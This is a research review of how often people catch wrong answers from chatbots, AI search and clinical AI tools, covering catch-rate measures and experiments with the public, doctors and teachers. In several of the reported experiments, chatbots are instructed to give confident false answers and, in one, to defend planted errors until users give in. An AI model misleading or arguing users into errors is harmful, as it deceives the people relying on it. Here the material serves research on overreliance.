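# How often people catch AI mistakes, and which features of an answer help them

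## What counts as catching an AI mistake, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers to what people type. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models, as do the summaries that search engines put above their results and many tools that suggest code to programmers. The answers are usually fluent, but some are wrong, and in most settings the user has to notice the mistakes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, observe that legislation and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight of AI in high-risk uses.

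Experiments on how people use AI advice became common around 2020, according to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*. Most of the early ones used programs that output a single label, and the person either went along with the label or didn't. A chatbot's answer is messier, but the user's options are much the same. She can accept it, reject it, correct it, or check it before deciding. Designers have added several features to answers in the hope of helping her:

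- A citation points to a source, ideally to the passage that backs the claim.
- Stated confidence is any signal of how likely the answer is to be right, such as a percentage, a hedge or a coloured highlight.
- An explanation is text that argues for the answer, whether or not it shows how the model reached it.
- A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer.
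- A suggested check is something the user can do to test the answer, such as a search to run or a sum to redo.

Finding out whether any of these works takes a measure of how well people catch mistakes, and the obvious measures turn out to mislead.

### Catch rate and false alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a person rejects or corrects. Acting on a wrong output is called overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. A programmer who distrusts a chatbot but pastes in its wrong code to meet a deadline is still overrelying on it. Ibrahim and colleagues also use the term more widely, to include giving an AI a task it should not have been given, but experimenters can count only the narrower kind.

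A catch rate means little by itself, because a user who rejects everything catches every mistake. So researchers also need the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that a person rejects. Many papers call this underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so a person who did this perfectly would have a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 0%.

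Suppose a model gives a user 100 answers, and 10 of them are wrong. The user rejects 4 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones.

| | User rejects | User accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Right answers | 9 | 81 | 90 |

Suppose a user checks 100 AI answers, 10 of which are wrong, and flags 4 of the wrong answers and 9 of the correct ones. Her catch rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and her false alarm rate is 9 out of 90, or 10%. She judged 85 answers correctly (the 4 wrong ones she flagged and the 81 correct ones she accepted), so her overall accuracy is 85%. A second user who accepts all 100 answers without reading them is right about the 90 correct ones, so his accuracy is 90%. He scores higher than she does on accuracy, the usual measure, even though he caught none of the mistakes.

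Overall accuracy obscures how often people catch AI mistakes, especially when mistakes are rare. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately and found that the accuracy of the final decision was the most common measure, used in 16 of them.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. The first user caught 4 errors but needlessly rejected 9 correct answers. Overall, that was worthwhile if missing an error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer, which is obviously true for a wrong drug dose but probably not for a wrong film recommendation.

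### Discrimination and acceptance bias

A user's catch rate can rise because she has become better at telling wrong answers from right ones, or just because she has become more suspicious of every answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates the two. Langer and colleagues apply it to people overseeing AI, where the signal to detect is a faulty output.

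The theory goes like this. Each answer leaves the user with some amount of suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more of it on average, but the amounts vary, so some right answers look fishy and some wrong ones look fine. The user has a threshold, and she rejects any answer whose suspicion exceeds it. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion of wrong answers and the average suspicion of right ones, counted in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula, which in terms of AI mistakes reads:

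$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0. A share of 84% gives about +1 (one standard deviation above the middle), and 16% gives about −1. In the example, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is −0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.0. A d′ of 0 means the user can't tell wrong answers from right ones. At a d′ of 2, a user who leans toward neither accepting nor rejecting answers would catch 84% of errors with a 16% false alarm rate.

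The matching measure of acceptance bias is c, which locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right]$$

A c of zero means that the user leans neither towards accepting answers nor towards rejecting them. A positive c means that she leans towards accepting, and rejects an answer only when she is very suspicious of it. In the example, c is about 0.77, which is a clear lean towards accepting.

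The table below gives three users with exactly the same discrimination (d′ of 1.03) and different thresholds, again with 10% of answers wrong.

| Acceptance bias (c) | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.77 | 40% | 10% | 85% |
| 2.14 | 5% | 0.4% | 90.2% |

In the bottom row, she is right as often as anyone with this discrimination can be, yet she catches only one error in twenty. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model*, a 2018 paper on people working with automation, gives a formula in which the best threshold depends on how common the signal is and how good or bad each outcome is. A strong acceptance bias is therefore a rational choice, not a lapse, when errors are rare and a miss does no more harm than a false alarm.

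Measuring d′ and c separately also helps in choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items later in a shift. This is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty rises, so a remedy meant to help them tell faulty items from good ones would not address the problem. Similarly, if a warning label on a chatbot raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, it may have made people warier without making them better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

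The formula for d′ assumes that both kinds of answer produce bell curves of suspicion with the same spread. Plain accept-or-reject data can't test that, but asking people to rate their suspicion on a scale can. In small experiments, d′ can also come out infinite. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), each participant saw four wrong answers and four right ones. Someone who catches all four wrong answers has a catch rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. One common fix is to add 0.5 to each of the four cells of the table, which turns 4 out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5. In simulations reported in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995), this distorted the results less than the main alternative did, though the average d′ came out too low.

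### The same words with opposite meanings

Studies differ in what counts as a "positive", so anyone comparing them has to check the definition. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which the judges were language models, counts rejecting an answer as positive, so a hit is a caught error and a false alarm is a rejected right answer. Palod and colleagues count a correct AI answer as positive, so their "recall" is the share of right answers that people accepted. A user who accepted every answer would score 100% on this measure without catching any mistakes.

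Swapping the convention leaves d′ unchanged and flips the sign of c. Some authors also drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which flips its sign again. "Sensitivity" is ambiguous too, because it means d′ in signal detection theory and usually means the hit rate in machine learning. Other terms are just unfamiliar, such as "corrective overriding", which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses for rejecting incorrect advice.

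Different denominators cause more confusion than different names. Palod and colleagues report "false trust", the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong. The user in the worked example accepted 87 answers, 6 of them wrong, so her false trust is about 7%. Her overreliance, the share of *wrong* answers that she accepted, is 60%. She can use false trust to judge how far to believe the answers she accepted, but it falls whenever the model improves, even if she gets no better at checking.

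### Disputes over appropriate reliance

Researchers even define "appropriate" reliance differently. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten use an older definition and ten use a newer one. The older definition is based on the final decision. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and not following right advice is underreliance. The newer definition, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, also requires the person's answer before they saw the AI's. It is based on how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Someone who starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and still ends up right has relied appropriately under the older definition, but isn't counted under the newer one. The newer measure better isolates the AI's influence, while the older one is closer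 to measuring whether the error got through, which is what a hospital or a newspaper cares about.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. When she is unsure, she should take the AI's answer, yet on the rare occasion that the AI errs, the standard definition counts her reliance as inappropriate. They would instead call reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever party she can expect to do better. This seems right as advice on how to behave, but someone who follows it perfectly can have a catch rate of zero. Measuring how often mistakes get past people therefore still requires counting outcomes.

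Counting caught mistakes assumes that an answer is either right or wrong and that someone knows which it is. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research review from Microsoft, point out that most if not all studies make both assumptions. But a chatbot's reply may contain nine accurate sentences and one false one, and a user may keep the gist, drop a detail and ask a follow-up question. Whether that counts as a catch depends on whether researchers score whole answers, single claims or the finished work. Most scoring schemes also count it as a catch when a person replaces the AI's wrong answer with a wrong answer of her own, so a caught mistake isn't always a corrected one.

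### Design choices that move the numbers

A catch rate belongs to an experimental set-up as much as to the people in it. Six choices matter most.

The first is where the errors come from. A seeded error is one that researchers put into an output on purpose, so they know exactly what there is to catch. Chen and colleagues planted recommendations that broke one stated requirement, and always kept on screen the customer review that exposed the fault. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the researchers have in effect chosen how hard the errors are to catch. Palod and colleagues used mistakes that DeepSeek R1 had made on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Natural errors like these are closer to what users encounter, but researchers can score only the ones they can identify with their answer key.

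Measured accuracy also depends on how common errors are. Half of the answers in the study by Palod and colleagues were wrong by design, because even people who trust everything would score well with a nearly perfect model. If half of the answers were wrong in the worked example, the user's 40% catch rate and 10% false alarm rate would give her 65% accuracy, against 50% for accepting everything. Her rejections improve her accuracy only when more than a fifth of answers are wrong. People may also be less attentive when errors are rare.

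A third choice is whether to let people look things up. Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could not verify the answer, to isolate the effect of the explanation. Their results therefore describe how people judge answers by appearance. When people have a search engine, the catch rate also reflects whether they bother to use it, which depends on how much time and effort it takes to find out whether an output is right.

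Instructions also affect how often people catch mistakes. Participants who must mark every answer "correct" or "incorrect" know that some are wrong and that their job is to find them. Someone asking a chatbot about a visa rule has no such instructions, so marking tasks probably overstate how often ordinary users catch mistakes. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included a set-up in which people answered before seeing the AI's advice. This gives cleaner measures, but it makes people think the problem through first, which they often use AI to avoid doing.

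Pay changes what it is sensible to do. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work this out for a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself. She gains most by accepting whenever

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the human are right, λ is the cost of her effort, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. If a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and the effort is worth 2, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 85% of the time should then accept an AI that is right only 75% of the time. Overreliance on these terms needs no laziness or confusion, only low stakes, and the stakes in experiments are often low. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, examined 97 studies that hired online workers.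 Of the 88 whose authors described the parts of the pay, 41 mentioned only a base payment, with no bonus for doing well.

Finally, researchers choose whom to recruit and whether to measure how well people do without the AI. Fok and Weld give the example of Avery and Blake, who sort images with the help of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when it is right. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. With the AI, they reach 82% and 55%. Both catch every AI mistake, but Blake still gets nearly half of the images wrong. A high catch rate can also come from people who already knew the answers and didn't need the AI or any citation or explanation it gave. Telling these cases apart requires a comparison with people working without the AI, but only about five of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis measured how the AI's advice affected accuracy.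 Twenty of the 22 recruited novices.

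## How often do ordinary users catch wrong answers from chatbots and AI search?

In the experiment that measures this most directly, members of the public who got a wrong answer from a chatbot rejected it about a fifth of the time. The rate varies widely and depends a lot on what people can check the answer against. It reached 42% when people were paid for right answers and learned after each answer whether they had been right. It was probably closer to 8% when the questions were so obscure that few people knew the answer.

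### Problems that people could solve themselves

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in all. The experiments used seven short problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

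In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 had an optional chat window with GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification each time. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. They rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they received there and 7.3% of the right ones.

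In the third experiment, with 450 people online, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and also learned immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. Their catch rate was more than double that of the other participants. The last two columns below give d′ and c, calculated from the pooled rates.

| Shaw and Nave's participants | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) | Acceptance bias (c) |
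|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

People who got the bonus and feedback rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so most of the gain came from getting better at telling the two apart, not from being more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. It's impossible to say how much the money contributed, because the same people got both the bonus and the feedback. Feedback may well have mattered more, since anyone who copied a wrong answer learned straight away that the chatbot could be wrong.

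Time pressure had little effect on the catch rate. In the second experiment, with 485 people, those who had 30 seconds per problem rejected 28% of wrong answers, compared with 25% for those with no limit. But they also rejected more right answers, 33% compared with 20%. Some of these rejections may be due to people running out of time.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still does the reasoning. The catch rate alone can't prove that people surrendered in this sense, because many would have come up with the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. Someone who would have said "10 cents" without help still counts as following the AI.

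Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot gets around this problem. In the first experiment, people who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer ready, about 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, about 14 points less. These figures include people who never opened the chat. In the second experiment, people who opened it at most once did about as well as people who had no chatbot, so the drop in accuracy was among those who opened it more than once.

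In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed fewer of them.

### Questions with the source close by

People who can't work out an answer may still be able to look it up. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have the source alongside the chatbot. They analysed data from 917 people in Britain and the United States, who each answered three rounds of three questions online about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each round came with three YouTube videos that contained the answers. The videos lasted under a minute for some people and between one and five minutes for others.

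About a third of the participants had only the videos. The rest could also ask an assistant running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had access to the same videos. For 301 of them, the assistant was meant to answer correctly in the first two rounds and falsely in the third. For the third round, Møller and colleagues instructed it to change details such as numbers and names, to mention real moments from the videos and never to hedge. Its answers in that round were wrong more than 90% of the time.

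People who had not watched the passage with the answer got only about 20% of these questions right. Those who had watched it did far better, getting about 81% right on long videos, five points below people who had watched it and had no assistant. But about 60% of the answers on long videos came from people who hadn't watched the passage, so overall a little over 40% were right, compared with about 75% among people who had no assistant.

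This is only roughly a catch rate, because some people answered without asking the assistant. The activity logs show how often people checked its answers. On long videos, people who asked the assistant first went on to watch the relevant passage 14% of the time when it was honest and 20% of the time when it was dishonest. On short videos, the shares were 15% and 27%. Some people evidently became suspicious, and the timings also suggest this. In the last round with short videos, the honest assistant made people about 15% faster, while the dishonest one made them slightly slower than people who had no assistant. Still, most people who asked first never watched the relevant passage, even when the video was five minutes long at most.

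The two honest rounds probably made this worse. When the assistant stayed honest throughout, people answered 37% of long-video questions in the first round by asking it without opening any video, and 59% in the third. Møller and colleagues present the result as one about trust that an assistant earns and then betrays, rather than about dishonest assistants in general. This makes the experiment a decent model of using a real chatbot, which usually gives correct answers before it gives a wrong one. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) had already found that people using AI search relied on it too much when it was wrong.

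### Questions that few people could answer

In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked questions that left people with little to check an answer against. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Text on the web rarely mentions such details, so a language model is liable to make something up. The model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. The researchers tried three stronger models in July 2026, which often got the other questions right, but all three got Monica's vehicle wrong.

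In an experiment with 310 people, participants could decline to answer a question, so they could reject bad advice without knowing a better answer. Those without a chatbot left 44% of the questions unanswered, for instance by writing "I don't know", compared with 3% among those who could ask for the chatbot's answer.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured how often people declined to answer and how often they were right, but not how often they rejected the AI's advice. One of their experiments allows a rough estimate, because everyone in the AI group was shown the advice without asking for it, much as people see the AI summary above a page of search results. These participants declined 1% of the questions and got 7% right. If all the advice was wrong, about 8% of their responses clearly departed from it. The true catch rate could be higher, since some of the wrong answers may have been people's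 own guesses. It could also be a little lower, because the marking was generous. For example, Step 3.5 Flash's answer had Monica driving a Fiat 500 instead of a Toyota, but someone who believed it and wrote "a car" would have been marked correct.

Among people with nothing at stake, those with AI also answered fewer questions correctly (9.2%) than those without it (27.5%). So the chatbot displaced right answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Some of those right answers would have been sensible guesses. For example, green was an acceptable answer for the colour of a cartoon turtle, which people could guess without having seen the film.

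Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely than not to be right. In the experiment that showed everyone the advice, these payments raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14% and the share declined from 1% to 7%, so the rough catch rate rose from 8% to 21%. Where people could choose whether to ask for advice, those with money at stake asked less often.

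In the first experiment that used these payments, people still lost money on average. Those without AI declined 21% of the questions and got 33% right, which works out to a loss of about 1.3 cents per question. Those with AI declined 2% and got 17% right, for a loss of about 6.4 cents per question. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the payments would do less to make people decline when AI was available, but they found no good evidence of this in any of the three experiments. The payments and AI seem to have acted more or less independently, and AI had by far the larger effect.

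The main weakness of these experiments is that the advice was almost always wrong and covered only one kind of question. Marcoccia and colleagues also didn't record whether people looked anything up. People would have better reason to follow an ordinary chatbot's advice, so it isn't clear whether they would be more or less willing to say "I don't know" when using one.

### Errors inside longer work

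Short answers are easy to score, but people also use chatbots for summaries and plans, where a false detail may appear among many true ones. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people recruited at two universities three tasks of this sort and a chatbot built on GPT-4. The participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and could also use a search engine.

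Liu and colleagues planted the errors deliberately. For the survival task, the chatbot gave a plausible but wrong ranking. For the article, they planted 11 errors that a reader could find by comparing the summary with the text. One version of the summary, for example, said that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of "particulates". For the trip, they planted 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices, that a reader could find with a web search. They also told the chatbot to stand by its errors if anyone challenged it.

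For the article and the trip, Liu and colleagues scored each person by the share of planted errors left in the finished work. This is a sensible measure of harm, but it isn't a miss rate. Someone who leaves a museum out of her itinerary because she dislikes museums also leaves out its false admission price, so she appears to have caught an error she may never have noticed. The score for the survival task compares each person's ranking with and without the chatbot, which doesn't give a catch rate either.

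Liu and colleagues were more interested in what people did along the way. A browser extension recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. A program then grouped similar stretches of activity, and Liu and colleagues looked for groups that went with high or low overreliance. They describe five patterns:

- In trip planning, people who kept many errors often pasted whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute, and left them as they were. People who kept few pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
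- In the article and trip tasks, some people read the task page carefully before doing anything else. This never showed up in the groups with high overreliance.
- In the survival task, heavy relyers went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked. Others read its answer once and then did the ranking on their own.
- When working on the article, people who kept many errors scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and copied or pasted a long block of text. Those who kept few made small changes to particular words and phrases.
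- Some people with high overreliance in the survival task stopped for a while, then typed and deleted messages to the chatbot. They had doubts, asked about them and came round to the wrong answer anyway.

In the last pattern, which involved only nine people, participants noticed that something was off but raised their doubts with the chatbot itself, which had been instructed to defend the error. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another wrote afterwards that they had argued with it and "it convinced me". A chatbot without that instruction might have corrected the error.

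These results don't prove that pasting or skipping the instructions causes people to miss errors. A person in a hurry will take these shortcuts and also miss errors, and the 15-minute limit put everyone in a hurry. Liu and colleagues also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might cut the pay of anyone who didn't take the experiment seriously, so the experiment is a poor measure of how much people choose to rely on a chatbot.

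### Confidence when the AI is wrong

People who accepted a wrong answer did not feel less sure of it in the three experiments that measured confidence most clearly.

The largest change in confidence came with the film questions. In the one experiment where Marcoccia and colleagues asked about it, people without AI and with no money at stake rated their confidence in their answers at 29.6 out of 100 on average. Those with AI averaged 75.9, although only about a tenth of their answers were right. Part of this gap could come from refusals to answer, since these presumably came with low confidence and were more common in the group without AI. But they made up only 17% of that group's responses. Even if confidence was zero for all of them, excluding them would raise the group's average only to about 36.

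Press reports slightly simplified the result. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* correctly reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%, but these figures don't all come from the same people. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. They may have been less common there because having to rate one's confidence encourages guessing.

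Confidence rose less where people could reason about the answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately, and their confidence was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Still, answers rated 10 points higher in confidence had 22% better odds of being right.

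With the videos, Møller and colleagues found that average confidence stayed around 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no assistant, an honest one or a dishonest one. People who hadn't watched the relevant passage were slightly less confident, but not nearly enough to reflect how often the dishonest assistant had misled them. Confidence also had little room to rise.

So a user's feeling of certainty is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. This matters because people tend to check what they feel unsure about, and a fluent answer can remove the doubt that would have made them check.

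### Why the rates can't be averaged

Kim and colleagues (2025) found a catch rate of 22% for wrong answers to hard trivia questions when the chatbot gave the answer without any support. The catch rate was 39% in an October 2026 experiment on silent code defects, which are faults that produce no error message.

| Experiment | Task and error | Whose answers count | Catch rate or nearest equivalent | Comparison without AI |
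|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Film details; made-up answers | Everyone who saw the advice | About 8%, or 21% with money at stake (estimates) | 27% right; 35% declined, or 39% with money at stake |
| Shaw and Nave | Trick problems; tempting wrong answers | People who opened the chat | 20%, or 42% with bonus and feedback | 46% right in the first experiment; 64% with bonus and feedback |
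| Møller and colleagues | Facts from videos; altered details | People who hadn't watched the passage | About 20% right | About 50% right (long videos) |
| Møller and colleagues | The same | People who had watched it | About 81% right (long videos) | 86% right (long videos) |
| Liu and colleagues | Ranking, summary and trip plan; seeded errors | Everyone | No single rate | Only the ranking task had one |
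| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Hard trivia; bare wrong answers | See "Do citations and source passages help?" | 22% | See the same section |
| Silent code defects (October 2026) | Faults in code | See "Do professionals and people supervising AI agents catch more?" | 39% | See the same section |

Three of the figures are close to 20%, but they measure different things, so their agreement is mostly luck and doesn't establish a normal catch rate. Shaw and Nave counted how often people rejected an answer they had asked for. In the video experiment, 20% is the share of final answers that were right among people who skipped the evidence, some of whom never consulted the assistant.

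The tasks also differed in how hard they were to answer without help. People working alone solved nearly half of the trick problems but knew only about a quarter of the film details, so equally careful people would catch wrong answers at different rates on the two tasks. Prior knowledge also varies between people, and a film buff may find a question easy because she remembers Monica's Toyota.

The kind of error also affects how easily people catch it. A tempting wrong answer to a trick problem matches a person's first thought, so nothing prompts them to doubt it. A wrong admission price looks like any other price, so people have to look it up to catch the mistake. Anyone who remembers that fire needs oxygen should doubt a claim that matches are useful on the moon, if they stop to think.

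Freedom to search may matter most. In the video experiment, participants who watched the passage were correct about four times as often as those who didn't. Careful people are more likely to watch, so watching doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap is much larger than any between the headline rates of different experiments, and an average would depend mainly on how many participants looked at the evidence.

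Comparisons within an experiment are safer than comparisons between experiments. When Shaw and Nave added a bonus and feedback, they kept the problems and the chatbot the same, so the rise from 20% to 42% reflects those additions. None of these experiments measures how often people catch errors in daily life. Depending on the experiment, a third, half or nearly all of the answers participants saw were wrong. Errors are usually rarer in daily life, and nobody has designed the questions to make the chatbot fail.

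## Do professionals and people supervising AI agents catch more?

Professionals and people supervising AI agents sometimes catch more mistakes than the public, but not reliably. In one experiment, no more than 35% of doctors caught any given error in AI-drafted messages to patients. In another, people supervising an AI that writes code fixed 39% of its hidden faults. Both figures can exceed the roughly 20% that Shaw and Nave measured among the public, but none of the experiments below gave professionals and lay people the same wrong outputs, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether expertise helps.

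### Doctors and nurses

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

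At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth edited each one but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. The experiment was small and simulated. Doctors might take more care with real patients, or less because they would have less time.

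Doctors seem to do better when they make the diagnosis themselves. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

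Doctors whose advice contained no planted errors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. The other group, which got bad advice in three of its six cases, did so in 76.1%. If that group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, about 62% of its answers on the other three were right. Some of those right answers came from doctors who never looked at the advice, so 62% is not quite a catch rate. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it shows that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not that those given wrong advice would have done better with none.

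Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to a catch rate in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI assistant called CORA and could change their own. In 48 cases, a doctor had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (65%). How often they did so depended heavily on whether they thought the sources backed CORA (see "Do citations and source passages help?").

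CORA's advice still helped the doctors much more often than it hurt them. After seeing it, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The 65% figure covers only doctors who had committed to the right answer before seeing CORA's.

The largest medical experiment used numerical predictions instead of a chatbot. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten past patients each. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest. They always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction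 of how likely an emergency was, AI notes pointing out relevant data, both or neither.

This method, which Morey and colleagues call Joint Activity Testing, tests people and AI together, both on cases where the AI does well and on cases where it does badly. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), they report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

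The fall can exceed 100% because the percentages refer to how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. A fall of 100% would close the gap, and a fall of 120% would turn it into −0.6, so participants would worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

Some of these cases had been easy for participants without AI, but participants who saw the misleading prediction followed it anyway, even when the notes beside it didn't support it. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". But 97% of the participants were students, mostly undergraduates, so the experiment is weak evidence of how experienced nurses would react.

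### Teachers who could work out the right grade

Professionals can also let an error stand when they have all the information they need to correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. The proposed mark was too harsh for some teachers' exercise, which had four right answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others', which had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI had.

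When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if they thought it came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

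The researchers measured how far each mark was from the fair one, not how many teachers made a correction, although Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the result as a lower likelihood of correction. A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been 3 points out. On average, about half of that error remained whoever was said to have made it, and somewhat more remained when it was attributed to AI. Some of the remaining distance may reflect a choice not to mark strictly by the list rather than deference, since teachers commented that grading should allow for things like illness and learning difficulties.

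The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The estimates are imprecise, so Goulas and colleagues warn that these groups may not differ from the others. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence is mixed. Teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's even when they saw a harsh mark, though the gap was smaller than for lenient marks. They gave these ratings only after grading.

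### Programmers judging AI-written code

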